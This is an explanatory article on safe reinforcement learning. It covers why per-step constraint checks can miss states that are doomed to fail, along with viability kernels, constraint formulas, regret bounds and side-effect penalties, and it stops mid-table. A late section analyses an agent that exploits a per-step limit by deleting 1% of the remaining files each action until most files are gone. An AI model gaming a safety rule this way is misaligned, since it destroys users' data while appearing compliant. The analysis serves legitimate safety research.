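# Safety constraints that hold at each step but fail over long horizons in reinforcement learning

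## States that are safe now and cannot stay safe

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of that score over time. Engineers use it to control robots, schedule the charging of electric vehicles and train driving software. These systems must be safe as well as score highly. A car, for example, must not hit anything. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that adds such requirements, usually as constraints.

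Testing a constraint at every step, the obvious way to enforce it, can miss the decision that makes a violation certain. That decision can pass the test and still leave the program in a state where none of its remaining choices can prevent a violation several steps later.

### The parts of a decision problem

The *agent* is the program that makes decisions. A *state*, written x, describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. An *action*, written u, is what the agent chooses in that state, such as how hard to brake.

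A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step. Training changes only the policy, searching for the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

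A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of the possible states and actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, the reward, the discount factor and a distribution of starting states. The rule may involve chance, but in the simplest version the current state and action determine the next state.

The agent does not control everything that changes the state. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) models the next state as a function of the current state, a control that the designer chooses from a permitted set, and a *disturbance* that the designer knows only to lie within given bounds. A driver, for example, controls the brake but not the wind or the other vehicles. For a software agent that calls external tools, a tool's reply is a disturbance. The failure described here can occur without a disturbance, and is easiest to see that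 way.

### The constraint set and the feasible set

The simplest safety constraint divides states into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A *safety margin* g(x) is a number that is negative exactly when state x violates the constraint. For a car that must not hit a wall, the margin is the distance to the wall. The *constraint set* contains every state with g(x) ≥ 0. Whether a state is in this set depends only on the present moment, so the car can check it with a distance sensor.

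The *feasible set* contains the states from which some policy can keep g(x) ≥ 0 now and at every future step. It is a subset of the constraint set. Long-horizon failures happen in the rest of the constraint set, where g(x) ≥ 0 now but no policy can keep g(x) ≥ 0 at every future step.

When the dynamics are deterministic, an agent can enter the gap from a feasible state but cannot get back to one. Every feasible state has at least one action that leads to another feasible state, since otherwise no policy could remain safe from there. In the gap, every action leads either to a violation or to another gap state, because a state with an action leading to a feasible state would itself be feasible. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) states that a trajectory can remain in the feasible set indefinitely, but fails within finite time once it leaves. That time may be long, and every state before the failure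 satisfies the constraint.

An agent that checks only the next state will never violate the constraint if it only takes actions that lead to feasible states. Checking one step at a time becomes a mistake when the check uses the constraint set instead of the feasible set. Engineers use the constraint set anyway because it takes much less computation to evaluate. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) reports that a standard numerical method can take seconds to minutes to produce one solution, even for a robot with only a few state variables.

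A state that is safe now but cannot stay safe is also different from a state in which the agent is stuck. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) shows both in a toy model with a handful of numbered states. An agent in state 4 has not failed but cannot avoid failing eventually. An agent in state 3 can stay safe forever but can never return to the other safe states. Similarly, a car that has driven into a dead-end alley and cannot reverse is stuck but safe, because it can stop and stay where it is.

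A state is in the feasible set if *some* policy can keep an agent starting there safe, but the policy in use may not be one that does. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore gives each policy its own feasible region, which always lies within the largest feasible region. A crash alone doesn't show whether a better policy would have kept the agent safe or whether no policy could have done so from its starting state.

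### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car is 10 m from a wall, travels at 5 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s². Braking from speed v at a constant rate b takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Here that is 12.5 m, which is more than the 10 m available. The driver brakes as hard as possible from the start, and a monitor checks once a second that the car has not touched the wall. The table compares this car with one that starts at 4 m/s and needs only 8 m to stop.

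| Time | Gap, starting at 5 m/s | Gap, starting at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | 10 m |
| 1 s | 5.5 m | 6.5 m |
| 2 s | 2 m | 4 m |
| 3 s | hits the wall at about 2.8 s | 2.5 m |
| 4 s | – | 2 m, at rest |

The faster car passes the check at the start and twice more before it hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. Both cars are at some point exactly 2 m from the wall, but one has stopped there and the other is less than a second from impact, so distance alone is not enough to distinguish them.

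In this example, the constraint set contains all states with a gap d ≥ 0, and the feasible set contains those with d ≥ v²/2. At a gap of 10 m, the boundary of the feasible set is at about 4.5 m/s. If the faster car was coasting at 5 m/s before the clock started, it left the feasible set half a second earlier, at 12.5 m, and this could not be seen from the distance readings alone.

A monitor that also predicts the gap one second ahead, assuming full braking, still reacts too late. It approves the states at 0 s and 1 s and raises its first alarm at 2 s, two and a half seconds after the last chance to stop. To catch the problem as the car crosses the boundary at 5 m/s, the monitor has to predict the full five seconds that braking takes. The number of steps it predicts is the *horizon* of the check.

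The required distance also grows with the square of the speed, so at 10 m/s the same car would need 50 m. LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* notes this quadratic growth in a section on *The region of inevitable collision*. It adds that the region shrinks to the obstacle itself in a driftless system, which stops as soon as the controls do. In such a system, any state that is safe now can stay safe, so checking the present state is enough.

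Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, ran a braking task of this kind with stronger brakes (10 m/s²) and 0.1-second steps. At each step, their controller planned a short way ahead and applied only the first action of the plan. It had to brake as gently as possible while keeping the gap from falling below zero for the next n steps. When n was small, the car crashed from states in which full braking would have saved it, because the controller braked gently until the collision was within n steps, and by then the brakes could no longer prevent it.

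Yang and colleagues mapped two regions for each n. The first contained the states in which the controller could find a plan that passed its own check. This region was larger than the feasible set because it included states that could no longer be kept safe. The second contained the states from which the controller actually stayed safe, and it was smaller than the feasible set. As n rose, both regions approached the feasible set, and at n = 10 they nearly matched it. A short horizon therefore makes the controller accept some states that cannot stay safe and fail from others that could.

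Learned policies have the same problem. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) compared their algorithm with four existing ones on emergency braking, starting each trained policy from the same 15 states. Three of the existing algorithms each violated the stopping condition from at least one state. The fourth always stopped in time, but its cost averaged 39% above the optimum, compared with about 1% for the new algorithm. The test is small, and the developers of one of the algorithms ran it. Still, the three algorithms failed on a simple task, with only two state variables and one stationary obstacle.

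### Where the gap comes from

Three things open a gap between the constraint set and the feasible set.

- **Inertia and irreversible acts.** What the agent does now can remove options it will need later, whether it brakes too late or deletes the only backup of a file.
- **An environment that reacts.** Other agents can close off the remaining ways out, and *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) warns that they may cause a collision even when the robot has done everything it could to prevent one.
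- **Small risks or effects that add up.** An independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one violation over a thousand steps.

Derajić points out that the unsafe region around a moving obstacle depends on both relative motion and braking distance, so a collision may be unavoidable while the obstacle is still far away. Stopping does not always prevent a collision either. According to the 2016 work on ground robots, a robot may stop where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it.

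Chance also complicates the definition of the feasible set. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires that the agent can avoid failure at all times with probability one. If every step carries a small risk that no policy can remove, the feasible set is empty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser standard, under which a state is irrecoverable if failure within a fixed horizon is highly likely whatever the agent does. This standard is easier to meet, but it does not cover failures after the horizon ends.

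### Other names, and where the idea comes from

Several fields arrived at the feasible set separately and gave it different names. In viability theory it is the *viability kernel*. Roboticists more often name the states outside it. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, defined an inevitable collision state as one from which the system eventually hits an obstacle whichever trajectory it follows. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* later connected the two vocabularies by adapting an algorithm for the viability kernel to robot motion. Computer scientists who study games call the feasible set a *winning region*. Their games normally include an opponent, so the winning region is usually the *robust* feasible set, the states from which one policy stays safe whatever the environment does within its limits.

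Hao and colleagues use "safe set" for the constraint set, whereas *Safe Value Functions* describes the viability kernel as the largest safe set. A claim that an agent "remains in the safe set" can therefore mean either that it has not crashed yet or that it can avoid crashing indefinitely.

The mathematics predates safe reinforcement learning by decades. Bertsekas and Rhodes wanted to keep a system's whole trajectory inside a "target tube", a prescribed region for each moment in time, under the worst possible disturbances. This is a minimax problem, in which the controller minimizes the harm that the worst disturbances can do. To guarantee success, they argued, one has to treat Nature as an active adversary that picks each disturbance to push the system out.

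The 1971 work covered a finite number of steps. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite Time Reachability*, asked when feedback control can keep a system in a region forever, and identified the largest part of the region where this is possible. He also found that being able to stay in a region for any given number of steps does not guarantee being able to stay there forever. For example, suppose an agent's first action is to choose the length of a countdown, and the agent fails when the countdown ends. It can survive any given number of steps by choosing a long enough countdown, but it will eventually fail whichever length it chooses. Bertsekas constructed an example with this property and showed that certain conditions rule it out. For instance, if a region has finitely many states and finitely many actions in each, a long enough finite horizon gives the same answer as an infinite one.

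Viability theory was developed from 1976 onwards, chiefly by the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. It studies systems in which each state can lead to many possible futures, and it identifies the states from which at least one future satisfies the constraints forever. These may be all the states in the constraint set or none of them, in which case every future ends in a violation. The theory's intended subjects included biology and economics as well as engineering. It kept some of the vocabulary of control theory, as the title of Aubin's working paper *Viability Tubes and the Target Problem* (1987) shows.

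Safe reinforcement learning adopted these ideas mostly in the past decade, under various names. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) divides states into a feasible region and an infeasible region, where states are unsafe under every policy. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the largest feasible set and uses it to constrain training. Yang and colleagues complain, with some justification, that this literature often uses terms inconsistently.

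Bertsekas and Aubin could start from equations for how the system moves, but a reinforcement learning agent often lacks them and must estimate the boundary of the feasible set from experience. This is difficult because the decisive mistake may come many steps before the visible failure. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to estimate the boundary from recorded data alone, by training classifiers to recognise the states that can stay safe over a finite horizon and extending that horizon recursively.

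## Ways to write a safety constraint, and what each lets through

An engineer has to turn "stay safe" into a formula before training starts. Training then searches for the highest-reward policy the formula permits, so the trained agent will probably use any loophole that increases reward.

Most of the formulas use a *cost*, c_t, a number that the agent receives at step t along with the reward. Costs are never negative unless stated otherwise. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 when the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run of the task and lasts H steps. Pr(…) is the probability of an event when the agent follows its policy, and E[…] is an average over episodes.

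| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost (CMDP) | E[sum of c_t over the episode] ≤ B |
| Expected cost at each step | E[c_t] ≤ b, for every t |
| Violation probability at each step | Pr(g(x_t) < 0) ≤ δ, for every t |
| Violation probability over the whole trajectory | Pr(g(x_t) < 0 for at least one t) ≤ δ |
| Almost-sure satisfaction | Pr(g(x_t) ≥ 0 for every t) = 1 |
| Membership in the feasible set | x_t is in the feasible set, for every t |
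| Constraint on the history | f(last w states) ≤ m, for every t |

B is the budget for the whole episode, b is the limit for one step, and δ is a small tolerated probability. In the last row, f turns the most recent w states into one number, such as an average speed, and m is the limit on that number.

### Averages over an episode

The most common choice is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a cost and a budget for the expected cost to an ordinary MDP. Suppose a collision has a cost of 100 and the budget is 1 per episode. A policy that collides once in 1% of episodes and incurs no other cost has an expected cost of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1, so it satisfies the safety constraint.

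Some constraints summarize the same costs more strictly. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covers several of them with one formula. It ranks episodes from lowest to highest cost and keeps a weighted average within a limit B, ∫ C(q) w(q) dq ≤ B, where C(q) is the cost that a fraction q of episodes do not exceed and w(q) is a weight. Equal weights on all episodes give the CMDP constraint. Equal weights on only the highest-cost episodes, say the worst 5%, give conditional value at risk (CVaR). Putting all the weight on the worst possible episode gives a hard limit that every episode must meet.

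In the example above, the worst 5% of episodes cost 20 on average, so a CVaR limit of 1 rejects the policy. The same limit accepts a policy that crashes once in 10,000 episodes, because the worst 5% then cost only 0.2 on average. A hard limit of 1 rejects both policies. But if each violation costs 1, even the hard limit allows one violation in every episode.

Stricter limits usually reduce reward, though part of that loss is avoidable. Yang, Jin and colleagues tested this on a ten-step toy problem with a budget of 15. When the policy could see only the current state, the best achievable reward was 15.00 under a limit on the average cost, 12.07 under a limit on the worst half of episodes and 9.40 under a limit on the worst tenth. When the policy could also see how its cost so far compared with the usual cost at that point, the best rewards under the same limits were 15.00, 14.40 and 13.93.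 Such a policy can take risks while it has budget left and become cautious when the budget runs out.

Many CMDPs also discount costs in the same way as rewards, which creates a larger loophole over long horizons. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 100 at step 500 counts as 0.66. A policy that incurs only this cost, in every episode, stays within a budget of 1.

A small enough expected-cost budget can still guarantee that most episodes have no violations. If each violation adds 1 to the cost and there is no discounting, the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.01 therefore keeps at least 99% of episodes free of violations, while a budget of 1 allows a violation in every episode.

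### Limits at each step

Limiting the expected cost at each step prevents a policy from offsetting a high expected cost at one step with a low one at another, but what the limit permits depends on which states the expectation averages over. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, average over all the states the agent might be in at that step. With a limit of 0.1, their constraint accepts a policy that, at a given step, is in a state of cost 1 in one episode out of ten and in a harmless state in the rest.

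In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) apply the limit in each state separately. Every action the agent takes must have a mean cost within the limit, and a low cost in one state cannot offset a high cost in another. This is much stricter, but it still allows actions that occasionally have a high cost. For example, an action that costs 1 10% of the time, and nothing otherwise, meets a limit of 0.1. An agent that takes such an action at each of 1,000 steps stays within the limit at every step but has an expected total cost of 100.

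Limiting the probability of a violation at each step is equivalent to limiting the expected cost at each step when a violation has a cost of 1. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* that if the agent applies this limit only to its next action, that action can still lead to a state with no safe action. Applying the limit to every future step from the start rules out policies that reliably lead to such states, but it still lets small risks add up over many steps.

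### How per-step risk accumulates

Let h_t be the probability of a violation at step t, given that there has been none before. The agent gets through step 0 with probability 1 − h_0, then through step 1 with probability 1 − h_1, and so on. Its probability of getting through the whole episode is the product

(1 − h_0)(1 − h_1) … (1 − h_(H−1)).

Because 1 − h ≤ e^(−h), this product is at most e^(−Σh_t). If the sum Σh_t grows without limit as the episode gets longer, as it does for any constant positive risk, however small, the probability of survival tends to zero.

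| Risk per step | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Keeping the total risk of a violation to 1% over 1,000 steps requires a risk of about 0.00001 at each step. Confirming a risk that low by testing takes roughly 300,000 independent steps without a violation.

Even if the risk at each step shrinks over time, it can shrink too slowly to prevent eventual failure. If the risk is 1/2 at the first step, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the probability of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. If the risk is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the sum of the risks stays finite and the probability of survival tends to one half.

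The product is exact even when violations at different steps depend on each other, because each h_t already takes the past into account. A per-step constraint usually limits the overall probability of a violation at step t instead, whatever happened earlier. The share of episodes with a violation then depends heavily on how violations at different steps are related. Suppose three policies each have a violation probability of 0.001 at every one of 1,000 steps, so they all satisfy the same per-step constraint. Under the first, a faulty sensor causes a violation at every step of one episode in 1,000, so only 0.1% of episodes contain a violation. Under the second, violations at different steps are independent, and 63% of episodes contain at least one. Under the third, every episode contains exactly one violation, at a uniformly random step.

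An engineer can limit the risk over many steps without knowing how the steps depend on each other, because the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the sum of the per-step probabilities. A limit of 0.00001 per step therefore keeps the probability of a violation over 1,000 steps to at most 1%. The limit would be almost the same if the steps were known to be independent.

Average risks also don't show where the danger is. The car from the previous section that starts 10 m from a wall at 5 m/s has no risk of being in violation after one or two seconds, but is certain to be in violation after three. A per-step risk estimated from many ordinary trips would not show this.

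### Limits on the whole trajectory

A more direct constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any violation. Because the limit applies to the whole episode, small risks at each step cannot add up to more than the limit allows. This constraint is hard to enforce because the agent has to judge each action by everything that may follow.

Wachi and colleagues built an algorithm for this, LoBiSaRL, for an agent that does not know the dynamics and learns only whether each action was safe or unsafe. LoBiSaRL assumes that every pair of state and action has a hidden score, and that a higher score means a higher probability of being safe. It makes a pessimistic estimate of the score for a candidate action and subtracts the most by which the score could fall before the end of the episode, provided the agent behaves cautiously from the next step on. The agent may take the action only if

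(pessimistic score) − L1 × [L2 × (steps remaining) + (L3 − 1) × D] ≥ z.

D limits how far the action may be from the one a known conservative policy, such as driving slowly at a constant speed, would choose. L1, L2 and L3 are constants that limit how quickly scores and states can change, and z is the lowest acceptable score. The term with L2 accounts for the drift that even the conservative policy cannot avoid. The agent therefore needs its largest safety margin at the start, when most of the episode remains.

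Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 randomly generated grid worlds with 400 squares and 50-step episodes, where a move went in the intended direction only 80% of the time. An agent that checked only the current step took 3.3 unsafe actions on average, while LoBiSaRL took none. LoBiSaRL collected 76% as much reward as an agent without constraints, and the step-by-step agent collected 86%. The comparison isolates the effect of looking ahead fairly well. However, even with no failures in 100 worlds, the true failure rate could still be up to about 3%, and the worlds' safety scores followed the form that LoBiSaRL assumes.

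The guarantee also weakens as episodes get longer. The proof multiplies the safety probabilities of the remaining steps, so if each is at least p, guaranteeing 99% safety over 50 steps requires p to be about 0.9998. (The printed theorem has 1 − p where the paper's definition of the threshold requires p.) The scores are bounded, but the drift term grows with every step remaining, so if an episode is long enough, no action passes the test at the start.

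Even when perfectly enforced, a limit on the whole trajectory treats a scratch the same as a fatal crash, and one violation the same as fifty. Once an episode contains a violation, the constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid more. The constraint also doesn't cover anything after the last step. If the episode ends with the car 10 m from the wall and moving toward it at 5 m/s, the trajectory counts as safe.

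### Almost-sure safety and the feasible set

Setting the tolerated probability to zero gives *almost-sure* satisfaction. A CMDP can also express this, with a cost of 1 per violation and a budget of zero. "Almost" refers to events that are possible but have probability zero. Suppose a drone crashes only under one exact sequence of gusts, and the gusts are drawn at random from a continuous range. That sequence has probability zero, so the drone satisfies the constraint. An opponent who could choose the gusts could still bring it down, so this guarantee differs from the one that the robust feasible set gives.

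Membership in the feasible set is the one constraint here that an agent can safely test one step at a time, for the reason given in the previous section. (Many methods describe the set through the safety value V(x), which is at least zero exactly in the states that can stay safe.) Zuo and colleagues define a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, working backwards from the end:

1. After the last step, every state counts as safe.
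2. At each earlier step, an action is safe if its mean cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to is safe at the next step.
3. A state is safe if it has at least one safe action.

The procedure needs the costs and the possible transitions, and if these are wrong, the feasible set is wrong too. With brakes that decelerate at 1 m/s², a car travelling at 4.2 m/s needs 8.8 m to stop, so at 10 m from the wall it is inside the feasible set. If the road is wet and the brakes decelerate at only 0.8 m/s², the same car needs 11 m. A feasible set computed from the dry-road model still includes this state, even though the car will hit the wall.

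The first rule also leaves the end of the episode unprotected, as does the limit on the whole trajectory. Both need either a final condition, such as the car being at rest, or a horizon long enough that the end doesn't matter.

### Constraints on histories and constraints learned from examples

Some safety rules apply over a stretch of time. For example, a machine may overheat if its average speed over the last 50 steps is too high, while a short burst does no harm. A policy that sees only the current speed can't check such a rule and may be unable to obey it. The standard remedy is to add the missing history to the state, in this case the previous 49 speeds. The extended state then contains everything the rule depends on, and all the other formulas apply to it.

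A limit on an average lets through high values if low values in the same window offset them. If the average speed over 50 steps is limited to 10 m/s, a vehicle that has stood still for 40 steps may drive at 50 m/s for the next ten. Because of inertia, a heavy vehicle can also be within the limit now but moving so fast that its average will exceed the limit a few steps later, however hard it brakes.

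Often nobody can write the safety rule down, but people can recognise an unsafe run. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, trained a neural network to infer such rules from trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. The network processes a trajectory step by step, keeps a running summary of the past and gives each step a probability of being safe. Multiplying these gives the probability for the whole trajectory, so one step with a very low probability is enough to mark the trajectory as unsafe.

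Low and Kumar's hidden rules included limits on a simulated walker's average speed over 50 steps and a ban on spending more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. For each task, the network learned from about 400,000 trajectories and classified 97–99% correctly. The agent then trained with the network's classifications as its constraint. The target was for 90% of its trajectories to satisfy the true rule, and Low and Kumar report that it met this target while still earning a good reward. On three of the tasks, an agent without access to the running summary did worse. The trajectories used to train the network came from an agent with no constraint, which is harmless in a simulator, but the violations needed to collect such data on a real machine would be expensive.

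*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) uses one safety label per trajectory, with no information about which step caused a violation. Its network estimates the probability that a trajectory is safe up to each step, and the method divides each estimate by the previous one. If the estimates are correct, the ratio at step t is 1 − h_t, the same factor as in the survival product above. A ratio near 1 means that the step did little harm, and a ratio near 0 means that it is the likely cause of the violation. The method assumes that the probability of being safe cannot rise as the trajectory gets longer, which is reasonable when nothing can undo a violation.

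To train an agent, they require the expected sum of the logarithms of these ratios to be at least log 0.9, which is a little stricter than requiring that 90% of trajectories be safe. For tasks without a fixed end, they discount later terms to keep the sum finite, so a policy can meet the constraint while its risk keeps accumulating. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a constant risk of 0.001 per step gives a discounted sum of about −0.100. This meets the constraint because log 0.9 is about −0.105, but only 37% of trajectories are still safe after 1,000 steps.

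### Training under state-wise constraints

In a CMDP there is only one constraint, and the usual way to train under it is to put a price on cost. The agent maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − B).

The penalty weight λ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of training, the algorithm raises λ if the cost exceeded the budget and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost was below it. If λ settles, it is just high enough to make the agent obey the constraint.

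A state-wise constraint sets a separate condition for every state from which the agent may start. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as F(x) ≤ 0, where F(x) is the discounted number of violations that the current policy will commit from state x onward. Since that number cannot be negative, the condition holds only if the policy never commits a violation from x. A single Lagrange multiplier for all states makes the agent too cautious where there is no danger and not cautious enough near a hazard. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) therefore trained a neural network to output a different multiplier λ(x) for each state.

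That network made training unstable. Even a single multiplier tends to lag behind the policy, staying low while the agent becomes unsafe and then rising so far that the agent becomes too cautious. According to Zhang and colleagues, a network adds two problems. Raising the multiplier in one state also raises it in similar states that may be safe, and as the policy changes and visits other states, the network can lose the high multiplier it learned for a state that is still dangerous.

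Their remedy adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, so the agent is penalized at once, before the multiplier has had time to adjust. It also computes the value that each multiplier should take next, max{λ(x) + ρF(x), 0}, where ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and trains the network to reproduce these values. Earlier methods only adjusted the network's parameters in the direction of higher or lower multipliers. On eight simulated control tasks, with five training runs each, the new method gave the best overall combination of reward and safety among the algorithms they compared. Training was less steady when they went back to the earlier way of updating the network.

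The network's learned multipliers resemble the feasible set. In a navigation task, they were high around obstacles, and the region of high values widened as the agent's speed rose, as expected from its longer braking distance. Inside the obstacles, the multipliers decreased as speed rose, because a faster agent leaves sooner and so commits fewer violations.

The proof that the multipliers converge assumes that expected reward is a concave function of the policy, that F is a convex one, and that the network can represent any function exactly. Neural network policies generally do not meet these conditions. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues also relaxed the constraint to F(x) ≤ 0.1 to keep the agent from becoming too cautious. With their discount factor of 0.99, a state that is certain to lead to a single violation 230 steps later satisfies this constraint. States closer to the violation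 do not satisfy it, so training still discourages the violation, but it may do so only when the agent is already close.

In states outside the feasible set, F(x) is positive under every policy, so each update raises the multiplier and it never converges. These states will dominate training unless the algorithm caps the penalty or can recognise them.

### What a learner can promise before it knows the dynamics

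An agent that starts without knowing the costs or the dynamics has to try actions to find out which are safe, so it will usually make some mistakes. Theorists measure the damage with two totals over K episodes. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with the best safe policy:

sum over episodes of (expected reward of the best safe policy − expected reward of the policy used).

*Violation* adds up the amounts by which the mean cost of the agent's actions exceeded the limit:

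sum over episodes and steps of max{c(x_t, u_t) − b, 0}.

The "max" stops costs below the limit from cancelling costs above it. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025) show why this is needed in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, using a policy whose cost is −1 in half of the K episodes and +1 in the other half. The plain sum is zero, which hides the violations. Counting only the excesses gives K/2, which means the agent never improves. Their bounds also count only the excesses, but they use the expected cost of a whole episode, so a good step can still cancel a bad one in the same episode. The formula above, from Zuo and colleagues, prevents cancellation both within and between episodes.

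In 2023, Xiong and colleagues published SUCBVI, the first algorithm with violation bounds for limits at each step that doesn't need a known safe policy. It applies to costs that depend only on the state. As Zuo and colleagues restate the result, total violation grows roughly like √(SKH), where S is the number of states. At this rate, the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero, but the total keeps rising and doubles whenever the number of episodes, K, quadruples. If every cost above the limit exceeds it by at least some fixed amount Δ, the total grows only with powers of log K.

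Zuo and colleagues' own algorithm, SVAE, handles costs that depend on both state and action. It estimates the mean cost of each action from experience and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. With these optimistic estimates and the transitions it has seen so far, it runs the backward procedure described above, and then chooses among the actions that might still be safe. With high probability it never discards an action that really is safe. The price is that it tries unsafe actions until it has enough evidence against them. With A actions, its total violation is of order

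H√(SAK) + S²AH²,

leaving out constants and logarithms, and SAH/Δ + S²AH² when there is a minimum excess Δ.

Its regret bound separates two sources of difficulty:

√(SAH × min{V, K × Var}) + S√(AH³ × min{K, C}) + S²AH².

Var is the largest variance in total reward among all safe policies, and V is the variance the agent encountered before its first unsafe action in each episode. The constraint can make this term smaller by ruling out actions with random outcomes. The remaining safe policies then have more predictable rewards, so the agent can compare them after fewer tries.

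C measures how hard it is to find out which actions are unsafe, which depends partly on how far ahead the danger lies. If an action is unsafe because its own mean cost exceeds the limit by Δ, ruling it out takes about 1/Δ² tries. If the action looks harmless but may lead to a state with no safe action, the agent has to reach that state and rule out every action there. Suppose the state has two actions, each 0.1 above the limit, and the agent reaches it in one try out of 100. Ruling out both actions takes about 200 tries at that state, so ruling out the action that leads there takes about 20,000. If the agent can reach the state only through several unlikely transitions, each one multiplies the number of tries needed. Zuo and colleagues also prove that some problems force any learner to lose reward while it works out which actions are safe, even when every safe policy has a perfectly predictable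 reward.

These results are about the long run. For a modest problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, the term S²AH² is 10¹¹, while the most violation possible in one episode is 100. Ignoring constants, the bound rules nothing out until the agent has completed about a billion episodes. The algorithm may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

Stronger guarantees require stronger assumptions. Zuo and colleagues note that several earlier methods satisfy the constraint throughout learning with high probability because they start from actions or policies already known to be safe. One method from 2024 needs no known safe policy but assumes that every state has a safe action at every step. Under that assumption no state can be a trap, so the constraint set and the feasible set are the same. SVAE assumes only that a safe policy exists from the starting state, and that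 policy need not be known in advance. The table compares SVAE with SUCBVI, CSTRL (Li and colleagues), and OMDPD (Zhu and colleagues), which also covers costs chosen by an adversary.

| Algorithm | Safe policy known in advance? | What the limit applies to | Total violation over K episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUCBVI | No | Cost of each state visited | Grows like √K |
| SVAE | No | Mean cost of each action taken | Grows like √K, or like powers of log K with a minimum excess |
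| OMDPD | No | Expected total cost of an episode | Grows like √K |
| CSTRL | Yes, with room to spare | Expected total cost, or expected cost at a step | Zero |
| CSTRL, extended version | No, but one must exist with room to spare | Same as above | Stays below a constant |

A known safe policy is valuable because the agent can fall back on it while collecting data, and move away from it only as far as pessimistic cost estimates allow. Li and colleagues suggest that in driving, a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits could serve as this policy. If the agent is given a safe policy but not its cost, their method still achieves zero violation. If it is given neither, it first uses some episodes to find a safe policy, and its total violation then stops growing.

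"Zero violation" here means that every policy the agent uses keeps its expected cost within the limit. If a collision costs 1 and the limit at each step is 0.01, an agent can collide in one episode out of 100 throughout its training and still have a total violation of zero.

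## Agents that optimise against a check made one step at a time

Suppose an agent earns a small reward for every file it deletes, and a safety rule lets each action delete at most 1% of the remaining files. The agent gets more reward for deleting more and no penalty for reaching the limit, so it deletes 1% every time. After n actions, 0.99^n of the files remain. The agent has therefore deleted half the files after 69 actions, 63% after 100 and 99% after 459, although every action complied with the rule.

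The arithmetic is the same as for the small risks in the previous section, but here the damage comes from optimisation, not from chance or an adversarial environment. An agent that has no incentive to delete files, and loses 0.01% of them per action by accident, still has 99% after 100 actions. An engineer who tested the rule on that agent would think it adequate.

The rule fails because it compares each action with a state that earlier actions have already damaged. A total limit of 1% of the original files would make the agent stop after its first action. However, comparing with the original state causes problems when the environment also changes for other reasons. Researchers have studied which state to compare against in work on *side effects*, which are disruptions that an agent causes but its task doesn't require.

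### Three baselines for a side-effect penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step

r(x_t, u_t) − β × d(x_(t+1), x′_(t+1)).

Here r is the task reward, x′ is a *baseline* state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a constraint because some tasks need irreversible acts, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase while crossing a room don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

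A penalty can also remove the advantage of doing damage in small portions. Suppose the penalty at each step equals the share of the remaining files that the agent deletes. Deleting 1% of the remaining files 100 times destroys about 63% of the original files and incurs a total penalty of 1, while deleting that 63% in one step incurs a penalty of 0.63. The agent will still delete the files if the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty.

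| Baseline | The state used for comparison | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the agent began | The agent prevents changes that it did not cause |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing since the start | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing for the latest step only | Delayed damage escapes the penalty |

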